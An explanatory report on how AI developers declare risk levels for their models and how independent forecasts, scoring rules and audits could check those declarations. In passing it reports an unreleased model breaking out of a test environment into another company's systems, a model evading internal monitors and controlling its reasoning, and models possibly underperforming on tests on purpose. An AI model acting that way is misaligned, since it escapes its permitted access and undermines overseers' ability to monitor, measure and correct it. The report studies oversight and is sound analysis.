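# Independent forecasts as a check on the risk levels AI developers declare

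## How AI developers declare risk levels, and what an outside forecast adds

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers, and then publish a judgment about how dangerous each model is. This declared level determines which safeguards the company puts around the model. The company's own staff wrote the scale and decide where each model belongs on it. Forecasting is one possible outside check. People who do not work for the developer can put a probability on the same question, and in some cases later events show how accurate their forecasts were.

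In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. In the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to stay at the baseline, ASL-2, only when a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, met this condition, but it had not reached that conclusion for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3. This was a precautionary activation, in which a developer uses the safeguards of a higher level because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

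The label on Opus 4 therefore meant that Anthropic had not shown the model to be below one threshold but believed it to be below the next. It did not necessarily mean that the model could help make weapons. Anthropic said it might loosen the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the first threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2, according to the system card, the document of test results that developers publish with a new model.

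The extra safeguards were substantial, although there was doubt about whether they were needed. Anthropic set up classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also added more than 100 security controls to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which would give Anthropic a chance to notice.

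### From a threshold to a set of safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that defines its capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI. OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is a good example of the steps in declaring a risk level, because the company published something at nearly every one.

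OpenAI first defines two thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's tests of the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes attacks for known flaws, but its training data may have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened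 operating system. It built one chain of exploits that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying machine, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the system.

No formula converts such results into a level, so someone has to judge. The threshold requires many hardened systems, but OpenAI's account of the expert work describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI concluded that the evidence as a whole was enough. A stricter reader could have waited for more evidence, but safeguards would have been weaker in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) faced a similar difficulty that February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It wrote that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

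OpenAI's statements about Astra's cyber capabilities became more definite over three weeks. On August 10, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and it released the model two days later.

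The declared level determines which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of development and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

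### The scales in use

OpenAI may change its two-step scale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company thought its framework, which mostly dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the old thresholds to place Astra at Critical.

Anthropic has largely given up numbered levels. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, the term ASL survives as a name for protections that the company already runs. For future models Anthropic found a fixed list of controls too rigid, and it now asks what a developer should be able to argue convincingly about the risk. The policy has four thresholds:

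- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known type with catastrophic potential.
- AI that can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of that kind, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
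- AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research itself.

The test for automated research is the most exact of the four. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and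 three times the efficiency, the gain is ninefold, and the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic revised its policy four times between the end of February and July 8, 2026, and three of those revisions changed the wording of a threshold. Anyone forecasting whether a threshold will be crossed therefore has to specify which wording counts. Forecasters have already disagreed about how to resolve questions about ASL-3.

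Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as levels of ability at which a model, without added protections, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets them separately for areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and runs tests intended to give warning before a model reaches one. Google DeepMind calls every such level "critical", while OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two levels. Neither company's scale corresponds to Anthropic's four thresholds.

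### Who decides, and what outsiders can read

At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft a risk report, which is a published argument about how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose. Colleagues then criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

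Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Under the policy, a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. The requirement therefore depends on the judgment that most needs checking, and a company that declares too low a level also avoids the review. The trust can demand a review at any time, however, and Anthropic has gone beyond the requirement in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI-research section of the August 2026 risk report with access to the unredacted text, when Anthropic had not declared the threshold met.

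At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, recommends a risk level and safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The staffing behind these assessments is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

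AI developers publish a good deal about the risks of their models. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. It may redact passages for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous details from spreading, but at least 200 employees see the full text. These documents can include unfavorable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, disclosed that the new model was better than the old one at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

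Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on verbal grades of likelihood. It calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and gives only "somewhat unlikely" for one supporting argument. Forecasters can't score phrases like these without a number, a date and an observable event.

### Two ways to be wrong

If a declared level is too low, a model with a dangerous ability has weaker safeguards than the developer's own policy requires. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No monitoring was running on the model because, by the chief scientist's account in Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This mistake concerned one model under test rather than a published level, but published levels depend on the same kind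 of judgment.

Commercial pressure pushes mostly in this direction, as the companies themselves say. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires on its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing cost. Astra's launch involved delays, and a large training run for its successors sat idle until August 28. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around the argument that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called the pull of commercial competition toward a race to the bottom "very real", and maintained that his company had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic does at least sometimes act against the pressure. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported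 on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

A developer can also declare too high a level, which mainly hurts users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and even tasks with no direct link to security. Developers may also have a commercial motive to declare a high level, since a company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. That motive is hard to demonstrate, and the expense of the safeguards weighs against it.

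The law gives developers reasons both to declare low risk levels and to avoid declaring them too low. California, New York and the European Union have built rules on these frameworks, as GovAI notes. If a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold and then falls short of its own safeguards, a regulator can judge it by the standard it set, which is a reason to declare a low risk level or write vague thresholds. But a developer that declares a model safe shortly before an accident is in an even worse position. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, now also describes its threshold decisions in securities filings, where misleading statements that overstate or understate risk can bring lawsuits.

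Precautionary activation makes the second error particularly hard to see. A cautious developer should apply safeguards before it thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed it, *C* the loss from applying safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss from leaving them off when the model needed them. Applying the safeguards has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 19 times *C*, to take invented figures, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. An outsider who puts the probability at 15% and a developer who activates the higher level may then agree completely about the model.

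### Probabilities that someone can score

Forecasts come from several sources. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people post probabilities for questions with written rules for resolution, the decision about how a question turned out. The site combines the answers and keeps everyone's record. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, the market's probability is roughly 30%. An expert panel is a group chosen for knowledge of the subject. Its members give separate judgments, and an organizer combines them. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in past tournaments. The term comes from contests that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran from 2011 with funding from US intelligence.

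The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in January 2026 one person had given a 30% chance, and another an 80% chance, that OpenAI would declare any model Critical by the end of the year. OpenAI did so in September, so the first person scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the second (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

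The error is squared to encourage honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term reflects chance, which no skill can remove. The first is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters who care about their scores do best by stating what they believe. A single score still proves little, because the person who said 30% may have been right to say it. Only an average over many questions separates skill from luck.

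Audits offer a different kind of check, in which an auditor inspects the evidence and reports whether it supports the conclusion. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly unredacted risk report. The company asks them to publish comments within 30 days on its reasoning, any disagreements they have, and whether the redactions were fair. Amodei wants to go further and place evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. Auditors can find the flaw in an argument and tell the developer what to fix, but events may never show whether they were right to judge a report adequate. A forecaster needs no access and doesn't have to explain the forecast, but must commit to a number. Comparing a forecaster's past numbers with what happened shows how far to trust the next one.

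Declaring a risk level can also involve forecasting. Anthropic's research threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. Zinner reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met based on what it expected from future models. An outsider who disagreed would be offering a competing forecast.

Suppose a developer declares a new model to be below a risk threshold, and a panel of forecasters puts the chance that it has crossed the threshold at 40%. Nobody outside the company can tell from this gap alone why the two differ. The developer may have misjudged the model, or understated the risk to avoid a costly delay. The panel may not have seen the test results that settled the matter, may have read the threshold's wording differently, or may have predicted what the company would announce rather than what the model can do. The two sides may also agree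 on the probability but disagree about how much risk justifies the safeguards.

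## What a forecast can and cannot verify

Forecasters who want to check a declared risk level can try to predict what the developer will announce, how the model will do on a particular test, or whether the model will contribute to real harm. Forecasts of announcements are the easiest to score because the developer's own publications settle them within months, but relying on those publications makes the forecasts a poor check on the developer.

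### Predicting the announcement

A developer may place a model at a higher risk level because the model has crossed the threshold, or it may do so although the model has not. The chance of a declaration is the sum of the two:

P(declared) = P(crossed) × P(declared if crossed) + P(not crossed) × P(declared if not crossed)

A 30% forecast that a developer will declare that its model has crossed a risk threshold is consistent with different chances that the model has crossed it. If the developer never declares a model that is below the threshold, the chance of crossing could be 60% with half of all crossings declared (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), or 30% with every crossing declared (0.3 × 1 = 0.3). More combinations are possible if the developer also declares some models below the threshold as a precaution. For example, if the chance of crossing is 10%, and the developer declares all crossings and 22%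 of models below the threshold, the chance of a declaration is again about 30% (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3).

A reader can infer the chance of crossing from the forecast only by assuming how candid and careful the developer is, which is what an audit should examine. Scoring the forecasts does not help, because the company's announcement determines which ones count as correct. If a developer wrongly declares a model safe, forecasters who predicted "no declaration" get excellent scores whether they foresaw the mistake or simply believed the company.

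A forecast of whether a developer will declare that it has crossed a risk threshold is more informative alongside a separate estimate of whether it will actually cross it. If a panel puts the chance of a crossing at 60% and a market puts the chance of a declaration at 30%, together they imply at most a 50% chance that the developer would declare a crossing if one occurred. However, the panel's estimate would also have to be tested against something.

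### Predicting a test result

If someone other than the developer can run a fixed test, the result does not depend on the developer's honesty. For example, forecasters might predict whether a model will solve at least half of a secret set of hacking tasks with stated tools and a stated budget. The result is available within weeks and can expose a false claim about the model's performance.

A high score proves that a model can do the tasks in a test, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities and never an upper one. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. When another project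 ran the same model with better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several. A forecast of 5% on the original test would have earned a perfect score while badly understating what the model could do.

A model's failure on a test is some evidence that it has not crossed a threshold. Suppose forecasters start at a 40% chance that it has, and the test would catch 80% of the models that have. If the model fails the tasks, the chance falls to 12% (0.08 ÷ 0.68). If less thorough testing would catch only 20%, the chance falls only to 35%. The result depends heavily on the catch rate, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full abilities.

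The test tasks must also be good proxies for the dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test task could not succeed at the dangerous one. If the model could reach the same end by a route the testers had not thought of, the score does not rule out the danger. A model might also underperform on purpose.

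### Predicting harm

Although thresholds exist to prevent harm, forecasts of harm are a limited check on whether a developer has placed its model at the right risk level. A model can cross a threshold without causing harm, because the safeguards hold or because no one capable tries to misuse it, so a year without harm does not show that the developer placed the model correctly. Catastrophes are also too rare to provide the events needed to score the forecasts.

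The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Some rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. If an organizer instead scored forecasters by the distance between their probability and the outcome, without squaring it, lower scores would still be better. Someone who believes *p* and reports *q* would then have an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). For any belief below 50%, this is lowest when *q* is zero, so a forecaster who believed the risk was 40% would do best by reporting 0%.

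The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) bases its market design on it. A forecaster receives ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. The expected score, *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), has slope *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) in *q*, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The logarithmic score is also a convenient measure of evidence, because the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the outcomes shift the odds that one forecaster's probabilities are right rather than the other's.

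Now suppose that a developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.3% when the true figure is 1.5%, and that an outside forecaster states the true figure. (Both numbers come from a forecasting study of AI and biological risk.) Each year ends in one of two ways:

- With probability 1.5% the catastrophe happens, and the outsider gains ln(0.015 ÷ 0.003) = ln 5 ≈ 1.609 on the developer.
- With probability 98.5% nothing happens, and the outsider falls slightly behind, because ln(0.985 ÷ 0.997) ≈ −0.0121.

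The outsider's expected gain is 0.015 × 1.609 − 0.985 × 0.0121, or about 0.0122 nats a year (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). For the record to favor the outsider by 20 to 1, the total gain must reach ln 20, or about 2.996 nats. That would take roughly 245 years, during which between three and four of the catastrophes would happen on average.

Until a catastrophe happens, the record will probably favor a developer that declares too low a risk. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.985 to the tenth power, or 86%, and ten such years would support the developer's wrong figure over the true one by about 1.13 to 1. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives a similar example in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. If a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance each year, one happens every 50 years on average.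 Until one does, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly zero.

Forecasting more risks would shorten the wait, and fifty independent risks of the same size would provide the same evidence in about five years. But the risks from a handful of AI developers are not independent, since the companies build similar models and face the same attackers. Forecasters could instead predict smaller, more frequent incidents, but someone would then have to show that rates of small incidents are correlated with rates of large ones.

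Paying forecasters for accuracy also gives them a reason to understate the risk of events that would prevent payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who predicts whether the firm will go bankrupt and collects the reward at the end of the quarter. A bankrupt firm will not pay, so the employee does best to report no risk. Forecasters of a global catastrophe have the same incentive, since they may not survive to collect the reward.

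### Scoring people against one another

Several methods compare a person's answer with other people's answers instead of with the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for them on the grounds that ordinary tournaments work poorly for extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The Overcoming Bias post *Surprising Popularity* argues that one such method has a big advantage over prediction markets, since the people who run it never have to learn the truth.

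In reciprocal scoring, an organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The hope, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that people who expect the others to aim for accuracy will converge on the most accurate answer.

Forecasters rewarded for matching one another could also converge on something other than the careful answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses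 the prize. The careful answer is the only stable one if the players know that at least one of them will always do the work, and if everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same result.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known, asking 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. The typical error was almost the same under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring (−0.52 and −0.53 on a standardized scale where lower is better), and both groups beat people who had no reward for accuracy (−0.34). Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, based on each person's full range of estimates. Lehmann points out that the experiment was easier than the full method in one respect, because participants were predicting a separate panel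 of superforecasters, whom they had good reason to think better informed, rather than one another.

The same researchers then asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to assess COVID-19 policies in the summer of 2020. The teams' rankings of 13 policies by lives saved were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. The teams also shared a large error in forecasting total US deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the country recorded just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring rewards teams for matching each other's forecasts, even when both make the same mistake.

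Secret information is a particular weakness when the subject is an AI developer. Forecasters who know something the other team doesn't know earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams find most things. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. That works for an obscure foreign article, but if a test result has never left the company, each outsider's chance of finding it is close to zero, and adding people to the team helps little. Friends on opposite teams can also agree on their answers in advance, so the organizers must hide who is on which team or use several teams.

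The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each one. People score higher for an answer that is more common than the group predicted, and they earn a separate reward for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of a panel answers that a model has crossed a threshold, and the panel's typical prediction was 20%. Those members score ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), about +0.41, for their answer. The members who answered "not crossed" score ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), about −0.13.

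In theory, the scoring rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An expert whose research points to a crossing will expect more colleagues to have reached that view than a skeptic would. The expert therefore expects the view to turn out more popular than the whole panel predicts, and can expect to score best by stating it. The argument requires a large group whose members begin with the same beliefs and update them on separate evidence, and it assumes that everyone else answers honestly. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often begin with very different beliefs. If every expert has read the same test report and it understates the risk, they may all give the reassuring answer and expect it from others, and the scores will not reveal the error. Respondents can also agree on false answers that score at least as well as true ones.

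In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most but did not explain why, so the experiments did not really test the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It can work well. In one study, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, who were told that truthful answers paid best, said 47%. In another study, the statement removed only part of the exaggeration and affected only women and inexperienced participants. The method would probably work less well on a panel of AI specialists, who can look up the theory.

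In the self-resolving market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, traders report probabilities in turn, and each can see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns or loses money depending on whether they moved the forecast toward the final one, which is used in place of the true outcome. If the final forecast is *r*, a trader who moved the probability from *a* to *b* receives *r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)). Someone who raised it from 20% to 40% gains 0.20 if the market closes at 50% and loses 0.09 if it closes at 20%.

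The final trader has seen more information than any earlier trader, and with enough separate pieces of evidence, that trader's belief becomes a fair substitute for the truth. The proof that honest trading is stable assumes that traders are fully rational, start with the same beliefs, and each hold some real evidence, and that these pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. The last assumption is doubtful for AI forecasters because they often rely on the same system card. If that document is misleading, each trader may count it as new evidence, and the market then closes on a confident but wrong forecast. Traders who merely repeat the previous number earn nothing, which discourages copying, but a group that secretly agrees on a closing price can profit by moving toward it in steps.

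There is little evidence on markets of this general type. Lehmann describes an online experiment with play money in which people watched draws from an urn and estimated the share of black balls. A self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have understood how the two markets differed. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

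Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for questions without a checkable answer and does not yet recommend any of them for use in science, policy or business. None fully prevents collusion. In one experiment on a related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people on a flat wage were more truthful. Theorists are still improving the designs. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, people do best by reporting an honest ranking when their reward depends on agreement with one randomly chosen peer. A panel could use this method to rank models by danger without giving probabilities, but its members would still be paid for agreeing.

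### If-then forecasts, and forecasts that change the result

A regulator may care more about how stricter safeguards would change a risk than about its size. To estimate that change, organizers can run two markets, one on the chance of a serious incident if the developer applies the safeguards and one on the chance if it does not, and cancel the trades in the market whose condition is not met. The difference between the two prices does not necessarily equal the effect of the safeguards.

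Karger and colleagues use face masks to illustrate the problem. A government is most likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one. Forecasts about AI safeguards have the same problem. Suppose 30% of new models have crossed a threshold. A model that has crossed it has a 10% chance of a serious incident without strict safeguards and a 4% chance with them, while a model that has not crossed it has a 1% chance either way. The developer applies the safeguards to 80% of the models that have crossed and to no others. The incident rate is then 4% among protected models and about 1.7% among unprotected models, most of which have not crossed the threshold. Accurate prediction markets would show those two figures, and a careless reader would conclude that the safeguards more than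 double the risk, although they cut it by 60% wherever the developer uses them.

Karger and colleagues would instead ask forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect at once while everything else stays the same. That is the right question, but no event can settle it, so the organizer must again score forecasters against one another. Markets that pay on real outcomes can identify the policy's effect if the decision is partly random and every option has some chance of being chosen. For a dangerous model, the decision-maker would have to be willing to leave the safeguards off if that option were drawn.

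Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. If a market puts the chance of a declaration at 70%, journalists and regulators may start asking questions, and the developer may decide that declaring the higher level is safer. Another developer might resist the pressure. If a company would have a 20% chance of declaring without a forecast, and each published percentage point adds half a point, the only accurate forecast is 40%, since 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. If a second company starts at 60% and loses half a point for each published point, the accurate forecast is also 40%, even though publication raised the first company's chance and lowered the second's. If a developer declares only when the published forecast is above 50%, forecasts of 0% and 100% would both prove correct. When a market price can influence a declaration, people also have a reason to manipulate it, which experimenters have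 tried in other markets.

Forecasts of harm have a similar difficulty, which Sempere compares to the prevention paradox. If a high forecast leads people to reduce the risk and nothing happens, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Asking forecasters for the risk if nobody acts avoids this problem, but their answer can't be checked once somebody acts.

### The case for asking outsiders

Defenders of outside forecasts argue that the relevant knowledge is spread across many people. Security researchers know how hard real systems are to break, biologists know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and people who follow a company closely know how it has behaved before. No evaluation team has all of this knowledge. *Evidence Markets* (2026) cites many studies in which prediction markets combined scattered information well and often beat other forecasting methods.

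Forecasters also have different incentives from a developer's staff, who may lose a launch date or part of the value of their shares if they declare a high level. A forecaster loses money or reputation only by being wrong. Karger and colleagues regard accountability as the main contribution of their method, because it lets people keep score in policy debates where nobody had done so before. Forecasts are also quick. The researchers' COVID-19 teams assessed 13 policies in two weeks, while politicians were still arguing about them, and a market price can react to news within minutes.

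Sempere defends forecasting more modestly, arguing that it "does OK" compared with other ways people have tried to understand the dangers of AI, such as books, think-tank reports, online debate and deference to prominent intellectuals. Sempere also notes weaknesses that are directly relevant to expert work. Forecasters usually spend little time on each question, because platforms pay badly or not at all, and common scoring rules discourage them from sharing what they know.

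The main objection to relying on outside forecasts is that the developer holds the best evidence. Suppose outsiders put the chance that a model has crossed a risk threshold at 40%, and the company has an unpublished test result that is eight times more likely if the model has crossed. Anyone who has seen the result should put the chance at 84%. If the result were equally strong evidence against a crossing, they should put it at 8%. The outsiders may be accurate on average, with four in every ten such models having crossed, but be unable to tell which four.

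This objection is strongest before release, when only the company and its chosen testers can use the model. Afterward, thousands of outsiders can try it. A market could also reveal some of what insiders know. The design in *Evidence Markets* lets participants submit evidence with or without placing a bet, so other traders can see the reasons for a price. But employees cannot submit the test results that matter most, because they have a duty to keep them secret.

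### Checking a random few

An independent body with full access can check a developer's claims directly, and it needs to check only some of them to score forecasters. Forecasters could first put a probability on every checkable claim the developer makes, such as that a model solves fewer than 20% of the tasks in a hidden set, or that its safeguards stop at least 90% of a batch of disguised requests. Once all the forecasts are in, the independent body would pick a few claims at random, rerun the tests and score every forecaster on those claims alone.

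Forecasters still do best by answering honestly when only some claims are checked. If every claim has a 5% chance of selection, the expected reward for any answer is 5% of what it would be under full checking, so the same answer still earns the most. Lehmann gives the example of ten scientific studies, where people have reason to predict honestly which ones would replicate as long as someone might repeat at least one. But partial checking weakens the incentive to do research. A forecaster who could expect to gain $200 from a day's research under full checking can expect only $10 at a 5% rate, so the organizer would have to raise the prizes twentyfold to get the same work.

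The organizer has to draw the claims to be checked after both the developer and the forecasters have committed themselves. Otherwise, each could be careful only with the claims they know will be checked. Organizers can reasonably favor the claims that forecasters doubt most, as long as every claim has some chance of being drawn. If claims that everyone trusts are never drawn, nobody scores the forecasts behind that trust, and a careless panel can approve everything without risk. Where the chances differ, the organizer can divide each score by its claim's chance of being drawn, which keeps the incentives equal.

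Checking a small sample of claims often misses the false ones. If 4 of a developer's 40 claims are false, checking 5 at random finds at least one 43% of the time, and checking 10 does so 70% of the time. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under natural conditions, scoring the unchecked forecasts against one another makes things worse. Rewards for agreement give people a reason to coordinate, and the organizer then needs at least as many checks to keep them honest as with checks alone. A method based on agreement may still be worth having where checks are very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) provides a scale for such methods, on which 0 means no better than paying people at random and 1 means as good as checking every answer.

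Random checks work for claims about test scores and safeguards, which an outsider with access can measure again. However, a second low score may reflect the same failure to bring out the model's full abilities. Random checks can't verify broader claims, such as Anthropic's verdict on undetected misalignment, because an auditor would have no test to rerun.

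## Experiments that compared forecasts with measured results

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them, has run two surveys on the biological risks that AI developers write thresholds for. Researchers could soon compare some forecasts from each survey with measured results. Forecasters in the first survey expected AI to match experts on a virology test years later than it did. Those in the second expected AI to help laboratory novices far more than it did.

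### Forecasts of when AI would match virologists

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. They then asked how the answer would change if AI had gained certain abilities by early 2026. If AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

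The experts thought safeguards could undo most of such an increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to trick them, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

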